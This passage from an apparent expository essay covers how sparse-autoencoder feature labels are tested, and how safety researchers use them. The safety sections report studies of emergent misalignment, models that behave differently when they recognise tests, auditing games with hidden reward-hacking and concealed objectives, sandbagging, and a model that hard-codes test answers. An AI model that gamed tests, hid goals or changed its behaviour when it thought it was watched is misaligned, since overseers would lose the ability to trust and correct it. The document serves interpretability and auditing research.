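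They applied the test to a dictionary of about a million features for one layer of Gemma 2 2B. Of the features they tested, 1,347 had an automated interpretability score of at least 0.9. Most of these did well, but 82 (6%) fired on no more than half of the new texts, including 23 that fired on no more than a fifth. To check that the new texts were fair, human raters compared 62 of the failures with the original snippets without knowing which were which. The raters judged 79% of the failures indistinguishable from the originals, compared with 83% for real activating text.

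Absorption is one known cause of low sensitivity. A feature for mathematics may fail to fire on algebra because a narrower algebra feature fires there instead, and training rewards the SAE for using one feature instead of two. This should happen more often in larger dictionaries, which have more narrow features, and average sensitivity does fall with size, from 0.92 to 0.94 in dictionaries of 65,000 features to 0.85 to 0.87 in dictionaries of a million. Labels score higher in larger dictionaries, so a researcher who chose a dictionary by its label scores would tend to choose one with less reliable features.

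These averages leave out most features in the largest dictionary. Tian and colleagues kept a feature only if they found at least 15 snippets that activated it in 2 million tokens, and if most of those snippets still activated it when shortened. Only 2,061 of the 10,000 features they sampled met both conditions, so the averages describe common features that need little context. In early trials, they also found that adding a machine-written label to the prompt made the new texts less likely to activate the feature. After reading samples, they attributed this to labels that were too general.

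Features that never fire in a labelling run can sometimes be activated on purpose. In *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025) wrote prompts for 1,850 Gemma 2 features that Neuronpedia listed as dead, based on the tokens that each feature promotes or suppresses. The prompts activated 62% of the features on the residual stream (the running activation that passes from layer to layer) and 9% of those on feedforward layers. Most of the successful prompts were a start-of-text marker and one other token. Such input is unusual, so some of these features may still never fire in normal use.

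### What the feature does to the output

Testing what a label implies about the output requires an intervention, and Huang and colleagues replaced a neuron's activation on one prompt with its activation on another. In their example, they record the neuron's activation on "The year after 2000 is", then run the model on "The year after 2023 is" with the neuron set to the recorded value. The model should answer 2001 if the neuron carries the year. If the model still answers 2024, the neuron does not carry the year in a way the model uses for this task.

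They ran swaps on tasks involving numbers, verbs, time expressions and places, such as completing "The capital of Canada is". They swapped groups of neurons, starting with the highest-scoring ones whose labels matched the concept. On most tasks these neurons changed the answers about as often as randomly chosen neurons, though on number tasks they changed them more often. Neurons chosen because their activations tracked the relevant words had much larger effects on every task, so the network contained influential neurons that the labels failed to identify. However, the researchers found no task where swapping a single neuron changed the answer, which suggests that single neurons were a poor unit to label.

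Gur-Arieh and colleagues ran a related test on SAE features. The subject model continues open-ended prompts such as "I think" with one feature turned up, then does the same for two other features chosen at random. GPT-4o mini reads the three sets of text and picks the one that matches the first feature's label. Guessing would be right a third of the time. For residual-stream SAEs in Gemma 2, GPT-4o mini chose correctly 49% of the time with labels written from activating text. Labels based on the tokens a feature promotes did somewhat better, at 55% to 57%, although they were worse at predicting where features fire.

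Combining the two kinds of evidence gave the best results on both tests. For example, one feature fires mainly on text about business competition and promotes words about war, so its role is probably to produce phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war". A label that described only the feature's input or only its output would mislead. When Gur-Arieh and colleagues read the labels of 100 features that had passed both tests, the input and output labels were similar for only 41% of the features and had no clear relation for 13%.

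Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, found that the difference depends largely on the feature's layer. They gave each feature two scores. The input score is the share of the feature's top activating tokens that are also among the 20 tokens it promotes most. The output score measures how much turning the feature up raises the probability of a promoted token. In the first half of Gemma 2's layers, input scores tend to be high and output scores close to zero. In the last third the pattern reverses, and few features score high on both.

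A feature in layer 8 fires on the word "primary" and has an input score of 0.82. Turning it up moderately has no useful effect, and turning it up a lot makes the model repeat "school". A feature in layer 22 has an input score of 0 because the tokens that activate it are not the ones it promotes. But it makes the model write fluent sentences about hair. An explainer that is given only activating text is unlikely to label the second feature "hair".

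Arad and colleagues report that discarding features with low output scores, which don't use the labels at all, makes steering two to three times as effective. Steering is the deliberate use of features to change what a model writes. Part of that gain comes from how they measure it, since the output score and one of their measures of success are based on the same promoted tokens. On AxBench, an independent steering benchmark, the gain was smaller but still real. Filtering raised the scores of their own SAE features from 0.293 to 0.546 at one layer and from 0.387 to 0.470 at another. Writing the request into the prompt scored above 1.07 at both.

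Testing one feature at one strength can also give the wrong impression. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, examined features whose labels described statements in which a model says it isn't human or can't do something because it is an AI. When they steered with these features, Qwen3-1.7B switched to a contemplative voice and Gemma 2 2B began speaking as a collective "we". They also found three features that could each be suppressed alone without disrupting the model, but suppressing all three at the same strength made it answer unrelated tasks with placeholder text. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) cites earlier findings that the effect of a single feature varies from prompt to prompt and is sometimes the opposite of what was intended.

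### Whether the model learned the feature

If features from an untrained network score as well as features from a trained one, a good score cannot be evidence of learning. In 2023, Bricken and colleagues compared a trained one-layer model with a random one, and interpretability scores clearly separated the two.

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, repeated the comparison on Pythia, a family of open language models, using sizes from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained SAEs on the activations of the trained models and of three kinds of null model. The first kind used each model's weights from before training. The second replaced every weight with random numbers that had the same mean and variance as the trained weights. The third did the same but kept the learned embeddings, the lists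 of numbers that represent tokens as they enter the model. As a further control, they gave the trained model a new random embedding for every occurrence of every token, so the word "stop" had a different embedding each time it appeared.

Llama 3.1 70B labelled 100 features sampled from each SAE and scored the labels by fuzzing. In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, the fuzzing curves for the trained and randomised networks overlapped, while the control stayed near chance. A sample of 100 could hide a small difference but probably not a large one. In the smallest models, the randomised networks scored lower than the trained ones, which fits the one-layer result, but the gap narrowed as the models grew.

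A randomised network can have readable features because it still treats the same token in a consistent way. Random weights turn "tasks" into a pattern of numbers that means nothing, but it is much the same pattern each time, and an SAE can find it. The control removes this consistency, which would explain why its scores drop to chance. Sparse structure in the input can also survive random weights. If an activation is a sparse sum of directions, **x** = D**z**, then multiplying it by any weight matrix *W* gives

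$$W\mathbf{x} = (WD)\,\mathbf{z}$$

The directions have changed, but the same few entries of **z** are active. In small experiments, Heap and colleagues also found signs that random networks make their inputs look sparser than they are. They leave open which effect matters more in full-sized models.

Labels can make random features seem more sophisticated than they are. In layer 24 of a randomised Pythia model, one feature fires on the word "tasks" in all three of its strongest examples. Llama labelled it as nouns for tasks, responsibilities or jobs, often in a professional or organisational context. A reader who didn't know the weights were random might conclude that the network had a concept of professional duty.

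Heap and colleagues did find a measure that separates the cases. For each feature, they took its strongest examples and calculated what share of the total activation fell on each distinct token. If *p* is the share for token *t*, the entropy of the feature is

$$H = -\sum_t p_t \log p_t$$

A feature that fires only on "tasks" has an entropy of 0 bits, and one that divides its activation equally among eight tokens has an entropy of 3 bits. In the trained models, average entropy rose from layer to layer. In the randomised ones, it tended to be lower and did not rise in the same way. Labels in the randomised networks also got clearly worse as features spread over more tokens. Some features in the trained network fired on many different tokens and still had accurate labels, and these are the best candidates for something the model learned.

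High entropy alone is not enough to show learning, since the control's features had high entropy and bad labels. Low entropy doesn't rule out learning either. The "don't stop" feature fires on one token and has an entropy of 0, yet it depends on the word before it, which a single-token detector would ignore. Heap and colleagues call entropy only an indirect measure of how abstract a feature is.

They claim less than the title might suggest, only that a high average score does not show that an SAE has found anything of interest in a trained model. They say the features of trained models are more complex than those of random ones, especially in later layers. They add that a random network does perform a simple computation on its input, and an SAE may be describing that computation faithfully. In that case the labels are correct, but they describe the text more than anything the network learned.

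Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the language model intact and randomised part of the SAE. In one version, each feature's direction started at random and had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point. On Gemma 2 2B, these SAEs scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for normal ones. They also came close on finding known concepts (0.69 against 0.72) and on making targeted edits to the model's behaviour (0.73 against 0.72). The restriction leaves some room for learning, because a direction at a cosine of 0.8 from its starting point can have 36% of its squared length in new directions. Even so, most of each direction was random, and the interpretability score was only 0.03 lower than for normal SAEs.

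Korznikov and colleagues also ran a test on artificial data, where they knew the right answer. They built 100-entry activations from 3,200 known directions, with about 20 active at a time, and trained SAEs of exactly the right size. When some directions were much more common than others, as in real text, all four types of SAE accounted for about 71% of the variation in the data. Three of them recovered only 7% to 9% of the true directions, almost all of them common ones. The fourth, TopK, recovered 43%, and 99.9% when all directions were equally common. The failure therefore depends on the type of SAE and on the data, and real activations may not resemble these artificial ones. Still, the test shows that an SAE can rebuild activations fairly well with mostly the wrong features.

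### Rewriting a layer from its labels

Most of these tests grade one label at a time on texts a researcher has selected. In *Partially Rewriting a Transformer in Natural Language*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) tested a whole layer's labels together on ordinary text. They removed the part of the network that computes when each feature fires and had a language model predict the activations from the labels instead. If the labels contained enough information, the subject model would keep working.

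The subject model was Pythia 160M. In its main experiment, the team replaced the feedforward network in the sixth layer with a transcoder, which has the same structure as an SAE but learns to predict a network's output from its input. It had 32,768 features, of which 32 were active at each token. The procedure then had these steps:

1. The automated pipeline of Paulo and colleagues wrote a label for every feature.
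2. For the last token of a text, Llama 3 8B read each label and predicted how strongly that feature should fire, using the expected-value method of simulation scoring.
3. A calibration step adjusted the predictions, and the 32 highest were kept.
4. The transcoder's decoder turned these into an output for the layer, and the rest of Pythia carried on from there.

This took about 327 million predictions over 10,000 texts. The researchers measured the damage as the increase in Pythia's next-token prediction loss. For comparison, they replaced the transcoder's output with zeros, which amounts to predicting that every feature is always inactive.

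When every activation was predicted from a label, Pythia performed about as well as an earlier version that had seen only 10% to 15% of its training data. Zeroing the output did about the same damage. Some of the loss came from the transcoder, since even with its true activations Pythia performed only as well as it had after 25% of its training. When Paulo and Belrose replaced only some of the features, choosing those with the best detection scores did less harm than choosing at random, and choosing at random did more harm than zeroing. They got similar results with an SAE on the residual stream of the same layer, using 1,000 texts.

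They attribute the failure mainly to false alarms. Specificity, the share of inactive features that the predictor correctly identifies as inactive, averaged around 80%. With 32 features active and 32,736 inactive, that means about 6,500 false alarms at every token. The table shows how good the predictor would have to be, assuming it also identifies all 32 active features.

| Specificity | False alarms per token | Share of predicted firings that are real |
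|---|---|---|
| 80% | about 6,500 | 0.5% |
| 99% | about 330 | 9% |
| 99.9% | about 33 | 49% |
| 99.99% | about 3 | 91% |

The same labels can look good in a detection test, which here used 100 firing texts and 100 silent ones per feature. At 80% specificity, such a test produces 20 false alarms and up to 100 correct detections, so up to 83% of the predicted firings are real. In the layer, silent features outnumber active ones by about a thousand to one, so the same error rate produces far more false alarms than correct detections. Labels with higher detection scores still had fewer false alarms and fewer missed firings, so the scores are useful for ranking labels, but they give little idea of how a label will perform at the real rate of firing.

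The calibration step, called quantile normalisation, reduced false alarms by giving each feature's predictions the same distribution as its true activations while keeping them in the same order. Suppose a feature fires on 10 out of 10,000 tokens but Llama predicts some activity on 2,000. Calibration keeps roughly the 10 highest predictions and sets the rest to zero. This removes nearly all the false alarms, but also any real firing that Llama ranked below the top 10. The uncalibrated predictions were so poor that replacing even 20% of the features with them ruined the model's performance. After calibration, the model worked about as well as with the output zeroed, because the predictor now missed many features that should have fired.

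The comparison with zeroing depends on how the calibration is done. Paulo and Belrose estimated the true distribution from 10 million tokens but had predictions for only 10,000, since each prediction requires a call to Llama. The rewritten model beat zeroing when they set the distribution using the true activations from the test texts, but a real predictor would not have that information. They expect that more predictions would also close the gap, but lacked the resources to test this.

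The experiment's subject model and its simulator, Llama 3 8B, are both small by current standards. A better simulator might apply the same labels more accurately, and the experiment can't distinguish a bad label from a good one that Llama misapplied. Labels longer than the single sentences used here might also do better. Even a stronger system would need a specificity of about 99.9% for half of its predicted firings to be real. Paulo and Belrose suggest showing the explainer pairs of very similar features, so that each label has to state how its feature differs from the other.

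## How labels are used in safety work

Safety researchers usually want to find the few features, out of millions, that bear on a behaviour such as deception, so they don't need labels good enough to replace a whole layer. They search the labels for features worth examining, and they use labels to name the nodes of an attribution graph, a diagram of which features contributed to an output and to one another. They also use labels to choose which features to monitor or steer with, and they cite labels in published safety assessments. The damage a wrong label does depends on what other evidence the researchers have.

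### Choosing features by their effects

A language model trained on a narrow kind of bad output sometimes starts to behave badly in general. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on wrong answers about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects. When they asked the model trained on wrong car-maintenance answers for quick ways to make money, its suggestions included robbing a bank.

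They looked for the cause with an SAE of 2.1 million features, trained on GPT-4o's middle layer. The search had four steps:

1. They measured each feature's average activation on 44 test prompts before and after fine-tuning, and kept the 1,000 features that had increased most.
2. They steered the original model with each of the 1,000 and kept the ten that caused the most misalignment without making more than 10% of the answers incoherent.
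3. They steered the misaligned models in the opposite direction with each of the ten, which reduced misalignment.
4. They named the ten, using their own reading of the strongest examples together with labels from o3, an OpenAI reasoning model.

Feature #10, which the team called "toxic persona", fires most strongly on quotations from morally questionable characters. In the main result, the change in this feature's activation separated every misaligned model in the experiments from every aligned one. This result does not depend on the feature's label. *Finding "misaligned persona" features in open-weight models* reports a partial replication in smaller Llama and Qwen models, where the features included ones for villain characters and gaslighting.

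A search through the labels might well have missed some of the ten features. One is labeled "first person narrative" and another "misc. fiction/narration". Both features can make GPT-4o misaligned, but a researcher looking for signs of malice would have no reason to examine either.

OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* applies the same method to features whose activation fell during the harmful training. Turning some of them back up makes a misaligned model behave well again. One of the ten strongest responds to sad news and expressions of deep remorse, which have no obvious connection to safety. OpenAI first labeled the strongest feature "explanatory content", using GPT-5 and manual inspection. It changed the label to "assistant persona" after finding that the feature fires more strongly than any other on the marker that opens the assistant's turn. Turning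 the feature up also made the model's answers clearer and more practical, while turning it down made them whimsical.

In another case, a label written from activating text would have pointed the researchers in the wrong direction. Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, ranked features by their estimated contribution to a bad answer. For feature *i* at token *t*, the estimate is

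$$\delta_{i,t} = -(\mathbf{g}_t \cdot \mathbf{d}_i)\,\big((\mathbf{a}_t - \bar{\mathbf{a}}) \cdot \mathbf{d}_i\big)$$

Here **a** is the activation, **ā** is the average activation over many prompts, and **d** is the feature's direction. The gradient **g** measures how the model's loss on the answer changes with the activation. A lower loss means the model assigns the answer a higher probability. If the gradient along the feature's direction is −0.5 and the activation is 3 units above average in that direction, the attribution is 1.5. Setting the feature back to its average would therefore raise the loss by about 1.5 and make the bad answer less likely. The method, which uses no labels, subtracts the attribution for a good answer to the same prompt and averages the difference over many prompts.

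Dupre la Tour and Mossing applied the method to a model with emergent misalignment and to another that sometimes endorsed a user's beliefs when it shouldn't. The same feature ranked first both times. Steering models with this feature increased misalignment by 53% and unwanted endorsement by 40%, more than any other feature they tested. GPT-5 had described the feature's strongest examples as long political argumentation, but its description based on text written under steering was "provocative, aggressive, and incendiary". The researchers named the feature "provocative".

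Attribution graphs also depend on labels for their interpretation, though not for their calculations. The strength of a link between two nodes is computed without their labels, but people use the labels to explain what the graph shows. Suppose a graph shows that a feature labelled "requests for weapons" contributed heavily to a refusal. If the feature actually fires on any chemistry vocabulary, the link is still real, but the model refused for a worse reason than a reader of the graph would think. Turning the feature up on a harmless chemistry question could expose the mistake.

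Starting from effects requires knowing which effect to look for. Wang and colleagues already knew that their models misbehaved, had prompts that triggered the misbehaviour, and could compare each model with an earlier version. They also ranked the features using only the fine-tuning data, without the test prompts. The toxic persona and three features for sarcastic characters were still in the top 100, and the team thinks that interpreting each feature on such a list might be enough to find them. With no known behaviour to steer towards or away from, the search would depend much more on interpretation. At five minutes per feature, a person could read the examples for all 100 in about a day.

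### Labels in a published assessment

Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card*, the developer's report on the model's abilities and risks, cites labelled features to support its conclusions. Anthropic wanted to know whether the model behaved well in safety tests partly because it recognised them as tests. On 100 "honeypot" prompts, which are invented scenarios that tempt a model to do something wrong, Claude Sonnet 4.5 never misbehaved, and more than 80% of the time it mentioned that it was being tested.

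Anthropic trained an SAE on the model's middle layer and ranked the features by how much their activation grew from an early version of the model to the final one. The card lists the top ten for each of six sets of prompts. A language model wrote most of the labels, and asterisks mark those that people replaced. Only 13 of the 60 entries have an asterisk, and they cover five features. One of these, "fake or suspicious content", ranks first for the honeypot prompts. For the features it discusses in detail, Anthropic also shows text that activates them and tokens that they promote.

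The researchers then turned down features related to fakery, fiction and simulation to see whether the model would behave differently. They also tested four directions found without an SAE. To make one of these, they subtracted the model's activation on "The following is a real scenario" from its activation on "The following is a fictional scenario". A direction like this gets its meaning from the two prompts, so it doesn't need a label.

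Turning down any of these features or directions reduced how often the model mentioned being tested. Turning down some of them also made it misbehave, on at most 8–9% of the honeypot prompts. Turning down ten randomly chosen SAE features by the same amount produced no misbehaviour. Since the directions without labels support the same conclusion as the labelled features, the basic finding would hold even if several labels were wrong.

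The effect did not appear in a test involving financial crimes, where the model never misbehaved under any of the interventions. Anthropic also checked 1,000 unsteered responses from an earlier version of the model and found that the features only weakly predicted which were misaligned.

Labels matter more to the explanation of the result. The features and directions might combine recognition of tests with a tendency to behave ethically, in which case turning them down would directly make the model behave worse. Anthropic can't rule this out but considers it less likely, because neither the prompts nor the features' examples appear to concern ethics. That judgment depends on what people think the features mean.

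Anthropic also reports that its comparison of the two versions found no features related to deception or secrecy, though it warns that the experiments are "far from airtight". This finding depends on labels more than any other claim in the assessment. The third feature on the honeypot list, for example, has the machine-written label "word fragments and partial tokens". If that feature also fired when the model was concealing something, the list would look the same. An intervention can test whether a suspicious feature affects behaviour, but no feature here looked suspicious enough to test.

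The quality of the labels matters, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 10% chance that training strengthened a deception feature enough to put it on the list. If a label would reveal such a feature 90% of the time, and no label on the list mentions deception, the researcher should lower the estimate to about 1%. If a label would reveal it only half the time, the estimate should fall to about 5%. These numbers are invented, and nobody has measured how often labels reveal deception features in a production model.

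### Monitoring a named feature

A feature can work as a monitor without an accurate label if researchers have tested it against behaviour. Wang and colleagues tried their toxic persona feature as an early warning by fine-tuning GPT-4o on mixtures of good and bad data. With 5% bad data, the feature's activation had already risen substantially, while the misalignment test still showed 0%. Misalignment appeared at 25% bad data for health advice and 75% for code. The feature was useful because its activation had risen in models known to misbehave, which would have been true even if its label were poor.

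Anthropic's more recent work also starts from behaviour. *Circuits Updates* (2026) explains that Anthropic's interpretability team typically finds a transcript in which a model does something concerning, then looks for important features active in it. The team can then use these features to monitor other transcripts or to build attribution graphs. The system card for Claude Opus 4.6 describes SAE features and attribution graphs as practical tools that Anthropic experimented with during its alignment assessment.

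According to the team, studying transcripts this way is still "unwieldy" because there are so many feature activations to read, and many of the features concern only syntax or particular words. Labels are a natural way to decide which features to skip, so a bad label can lead researchers to miss a relevant one even when they are investigating a known problem.

One proposed remedy is to average the activations over a whole turn of a conversation and train an SAE on the averages. In an experiment on a Qwen model, one turn wrongly gave 95 as the highest number below 100 without a 9 in it. The strongest features of an ordinary SAE concerned digits and arithmetic, while the strongest feature of the averaged SAE concerned wrong answers to number puzzles, which is closer to what an auditor would want to know. Claude Sonnet 4.6 preferred the averaged features to the ordinary ones 77% of the time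 as a complete description of a turn. However, it was less accurate when using them to pick out a particular turn from a set of ten (74% against 95%), probably because they leave out specific words. People have less to read with the averaged SAE, but they still have to trust the feature descriptions.

Anthropic has also used named features to monitor training. According to *Section 4b*, part of an independent online summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, an automated system identified features for deception, distress and reward hacking (exploiting flaws in the scoring to get a high score in training) and used them to check samples of training transcripts. Another page of the summary, *White-Box Interpretability*, explains that Anthropic used attribution to identify causally important features. One of the features is labelled "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing". A feature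 that merely recognised the topic of guilt could easily get the same label, though many readers would take the label to mean that the model has something like a guilty conscience.

Suppose a monitor relies on a feature labelled "deception" that actually fires on stories about liars. It will raise false alarms on fiction, and a person who reads the flagged transcripts will soon notice. It may also miss lies the model itself tells, and a person who reads only flagged transcripts won't see them. Testing the monitor on transcripts that contain known lies would reveal this problem.

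### Agents that read the labels

Researchers can measure whether labels help an investigation by running an auditing game, in which one team gives a model a hidden flaw and another tries to find it. In a 2025 game run by Marks and colleagues, a model had learned to pursue reward hacking and conceal that objective. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four human teams found the objective. A human team can play each game only once, because afterwards it knows the answer.

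Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes a language-model agent that played the same game repeatedly. The agent could talk to the model, search its training data and use interpretability tools. It solved the game in 13% of attempts on its own and in 42% when Anthropic ran many copies in parallel and pooled their findings. In one example, the agent suspected from interpretability evidence that the model recommended bottled water too often, and confirmed this by questioning the model. Anthropic calls both the interpretability tools and the data search key to winning, so it is unclear how much the feature labels contributed. The agent also tended to fixate on its early hypotheses, which would make a misleading label more harmful. Anthropic used the same game to develop the agent, so the agent may succeed less often on other models.

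In AuditBench, a broader test, Sheshadri and colleagues gave each of 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user or secretly favouring Russia's interests, and trained them not to admit it. Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated every model 16 times with each set of tools, and made ten guesses at the end of each run. A run succeeded if another language model judged that one of the guesses matched the hidden behaviour.

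The SAE tool showed the investigator which features were active inside the model on 50 general prompts. It used an SAE from the company Goodfire, whose feature descriptions also come from a language model. Before the investigator saw the results, another model discarded the tokens where the active features had no common theme. No person read the underlying examples during an investigation, although the investigator could test its ideas by questioning the model it was investigating.

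The SAE tool and its labels brought little benefit on any type of model in the benchmark. The investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs with ordinary chat alone. The best tool raised the rate to 58.0% without needing access to activations. It had an auxiliary model write varied openings, which the subject model continued as plain text.

The SAE tool did help in one case, with a model that was sceptical of AI regulation only when a user raised specific legislation. The investigator discovered this in one of 16 runs with chat alone and in eight of 16 with the SAE tool, because labels about regulation and criticism of government prompted it to ask about AI policy. Three other tools did better, with 14 or 15 successes each.

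An accurate label was not always enough for the investigator to find the problem either. Another model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that returned the expected test answers. The SAE tool surfaced a directly relevant feature, for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the investigator asked general questions about puzzles and code and never identified the cheating.

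Human auditors sometimes do without SAEs. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) asked a team to identify models that deliberately underperformed on tests. The team didn't use SAEs because training one for each model would have taken too much time. Its most effective method was to train a model on one correct solution and see how much its performance improved. This exposed one of the two underperforming models, but some models that weren't underperforming also improved, so the method wasn't reliable.

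After the game, Taylor and colleagues examined the two underperforming models with Goodfire's SAE, this time knowing the answer. They found features with suggestive labels, including one about acknowledging possible errors, but that feature's activation only weakly tracked how much a model was underperforming. In the original Llama model, which had no hidden flaw, the most active feature on the tests had a label about refusing an unethical request, even though the tests contained no explicit refusals. An auditor who trusted that label could have wrongly concluded that the model was deliberately underperforming. Taylor and colleagues did not intervene on these features, and they remained divided on whether SAEs would have helped the team.

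### Which uses depend on the label

The consequences of a wrong label depend on the claim that a researcher makes, even when the technique is the same.

| Use | If the label is wrong | What can catch the error |
|---|---|---|
| Searching for features to examine | A false lead wastes time, and a relevant feature may go unnoticed | Reading examples, or ranking features by their effects |
| Naming nodes in an attribution graph | The links hold, but the explanation may be wrong | Interventions on the named features |
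| Steering with a named feature | The measured effect holds, but the reason given for it may be wrong | Comparison with random features and with directions that need no label |
| Monitoring a named feature | The monitor may miss the behaviour it is supposed to detect | Tests on transcripts where the behaviour is known |
| Reporting that a feature affects behaviour | The feature needs a new name, but its effect remains | Interventions |
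| Reporting that no dangerous feature appeared | The report loses much of its support | Reading examples for every feature on the list, including those with harmless labels |

If a researcher uses a label only to choose which feature to examine, and checks the feature before drawing a conclusion, a wrong label only wastes time. OpenAI's persona research and Anthropic's experiments on test recognition largely used labels this way, with activations and interventions supporting the main findings. Explanations of why a model behaved as it did are more vulnerable to wrong labels. If the labels were wrong, monitors that nobody has tested against known behaviour would fail outright, as would assurances that a model lacks a dangerous feature because no label mentions one.

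## Which parts of the labelling process are not understood

A wrong label is easier to catch if people can see how it was produced, but with language models they can see this only partly. Anyone can download an open model such as Llama 3.1 70B and look up every number it uses to write a label, but they won't learn from those numbers why it wrote "the word *stop*" and not "*stop* after a negation". Philosophers of science call this kind of gap opacity, and they wrote about it in computer simulations long before language models could label features.

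### What makes a process opaque

Humphreys (2009), in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, calls a process epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if the person does not know all of its epistemically relevant elements at that time. The process is essentially opaque if the person could never know all of them, given the kind of being they are. Which elements are relevant depends on the process. In labelling, the order of the examples in the prompt may be relevant, because a different order could lead to a different label.

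Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, treat the relevant elements as the steps of a justification. A person can then fail either by having no access to the steps or by being unable to survey them, which means checking them all in the time available. Open models give people access to the steps but don't make them possible to survey. A language model performs roughly two arithmetic operations per parameter for each token it reads. An explainer with 70 billion parameters that reads 40 examples of 32 tokens each therefore performs about 180 trillion operations before it writes a word. A person checking one operation per second would need 5.7 million years.

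If the two accounts are combined, a process is opaque when its users cannot follow or survey the steps that make its output correct or incorrect. Alvarado (2021), in *Explaining Epistemic Opacity*, argues that some opacity in machine learning does not come from the user's limitations, so a cleverer or better-trained user might not help.

Creel, in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, separates three levels of transparency. Functional transparency is knowing which algorithm a program carries out, structural transparency is knowing how the code carries it out, and run transparency is knowing what happened on one occasion, with particular hardware and data. A person can have any of these without the others. For example, the code and prompt template behind Neuronpedia's label about "Neuron 4" would look fine to a reader. The fault shows up only in the record of that run, where every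 activation GPT-4-turbo received was zero.

Creel adds that a machine learning system contains at least two algorithms, the one that guides the learning and the one that the system learns. Programmers write the first, but training produces the second, and nobody has a description of it. In a small enough network, a person could trace every neuron's response to an image and still not know why the network classifies it correctly, or how much each neuron contributed. Duede (2022), in *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery*, writes that a neural network is fully transparent in a mathematical sense, because every weight can be inspected, but that the weights have no readable meaning in terms of what the network is about.

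The philosopher Florian Boge draws a related distinction between how a network learns and what it learns. Doboszewski and Elder (2026), in *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging*, use a case from cosmology to illustrate how what a network learns can be opaque. Researchers trained networks on simulated galaxies to estimate how much matter the universe contains. A network could get within about 10% of the right answer from a single galaxy, but networks trained on galaxies from one simulation failed on galaxies from another, and vice versa. The researchers had chosen the training procedure, but they could not easily tell which patterns the networks had learned that held in only one simulation.

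### The labelling chain as an instrument

An instrument is anything whose output people take as evidence about something else. A thermometer reading, for example, is evidence about the soup. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computer Simulations in Science* describes a recent view that simulations are also scientific instruments. Whether something is an instrument depends on how people use it. A language model is one when researchers read its label as evidence about a feature, but not when it writes a poem. The scorer is also an instrument, though its output is evidence about the label.

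Humphreys notes that philosophers have long disputed whether users need to know what happens between an instrument's input and its output. In the labelling chain, how much users can know varies by component.

A patient person could do the SAE's arithmetic for a single feature by hand, and the training objective is a short formula. But the formula and the weights don't show why training produced the feature's direction or how that direction relates to the text. The SAE's input is an activation from the subject model, whose own calculation is far too long for a person to follow.

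**Example selection** is ordinary code that any programmer can follow, yet choosing only the examples that activate a feature most strongly causes some of the best-documented errors in labels. Understanding the code does not prevent these errors, because the feature may behave differently on text that nobody has run through the model.

The explainer is much harder to follow. If it is GPT-4 or Claude, its weights are also secret, but Creel treats secrecy as a separate problem, and using an open model removes it. With Llama, researchers can inspect the weights, the prompt and the probability of each token in the label. They can also delete one example and see whether the label changes. If it does, they know that the label depends on the example, but not why.

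Asking the explainer for its reasons would produce more text by the same process that produced the label. Doboszewski and Elder cite the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin's objection to a common way of explaining an opaque model, building a simpler one that gives similar answers. The simpler model shows one way the opaque one might work, which may not be the way it does work. Similarly, an explainer's account of its own label may describe a way the label could have been produced, but not the way it was.

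The **scorer**'s final arithmetic is transparent, but the predictions that go into it are not. Suppose a simulator is given the label "*stop*, usually after a negation" and assigns a 70% probability to zero activation for the "stop" in "bus stop". The score would be the same whether it applied the label correctly or followed the warning in its prompt that most activations will be zero.

The **prompts** are about a page of plain text, but their effects are hard to predict from reading them. Lee and colleagues had to run an experiment to learn that their simpler format helped GPT-3.5 but made no clear difference to GPT-4.

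| Component | Open to inspection | Still unexplained |
|---|---|---|
| SAE | Objective, training code, weights, each feature's direction | Why training settled on these directions, and what they stand for in the subject model |
| Example selection | The whole procedure and the excerpts it chose | Nothing in the procedure, but the feature's behaviour on other text is unknown |
| Explainer | Prompt and label; for open models, also weights and token probabilities | Why it chose this phrase, and how much of it came from the examples |
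| Scorer | Test texts, predictions, scoring formula | Why it made each prediction, and whether it reads the label as a person would |
| Prompts | Every word | Why a wording or format works better with one model than with another |

The table assumes the SAE is public. If a company keeps its SAE private, outsiders may have only the published labels and examples.

Because the components work together, it can be hard to tell which one is at fault. When a simulation score is low, for instance, either the label or the simulator could be to blame. Doboszewski and Elder describe the same difficulty in the work of the Event Horizon Telescope (EHT), a worldwide network of radio telescopes that produced the first image of a black hole's shadow. The EHT team tested simulations of the hot gas around the black hole at the centre of our galaxy against eleven observational constraints. No simulation passed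 them all, and the team could not say whether the physics was incomplete, one of the constraints was wrong, or the failure was numerical.

Doboszewski and Elder call these simulations opaque because scientists cannot tell which aspects of them account for their successes and failures. They find this more troubling than the opacity of the neural networks that astronomers might use. Researchers who study labels are somewhat better off because they can swap one component at a time. Paulo and colleagues did this when they had Llama and Claude score the same labels.

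### Thermometers, microscopes and a telescope

People used thermometers long before they had a sound theory of heat. Lecture notes from NYU on the work of Hasok Chang, a historian and philosopher of science, compare thermometers filled with different liquids. All of them read 0 at water's freezing point and 100 at its boiling point, but they gave different readings in between.

| Mercury | Alcohol | Water |
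|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 25 | 22 | 5 |
| 50 | 44 | 26 |
| 75 | 70 | 57 |
| 100 | 100 | 100 |

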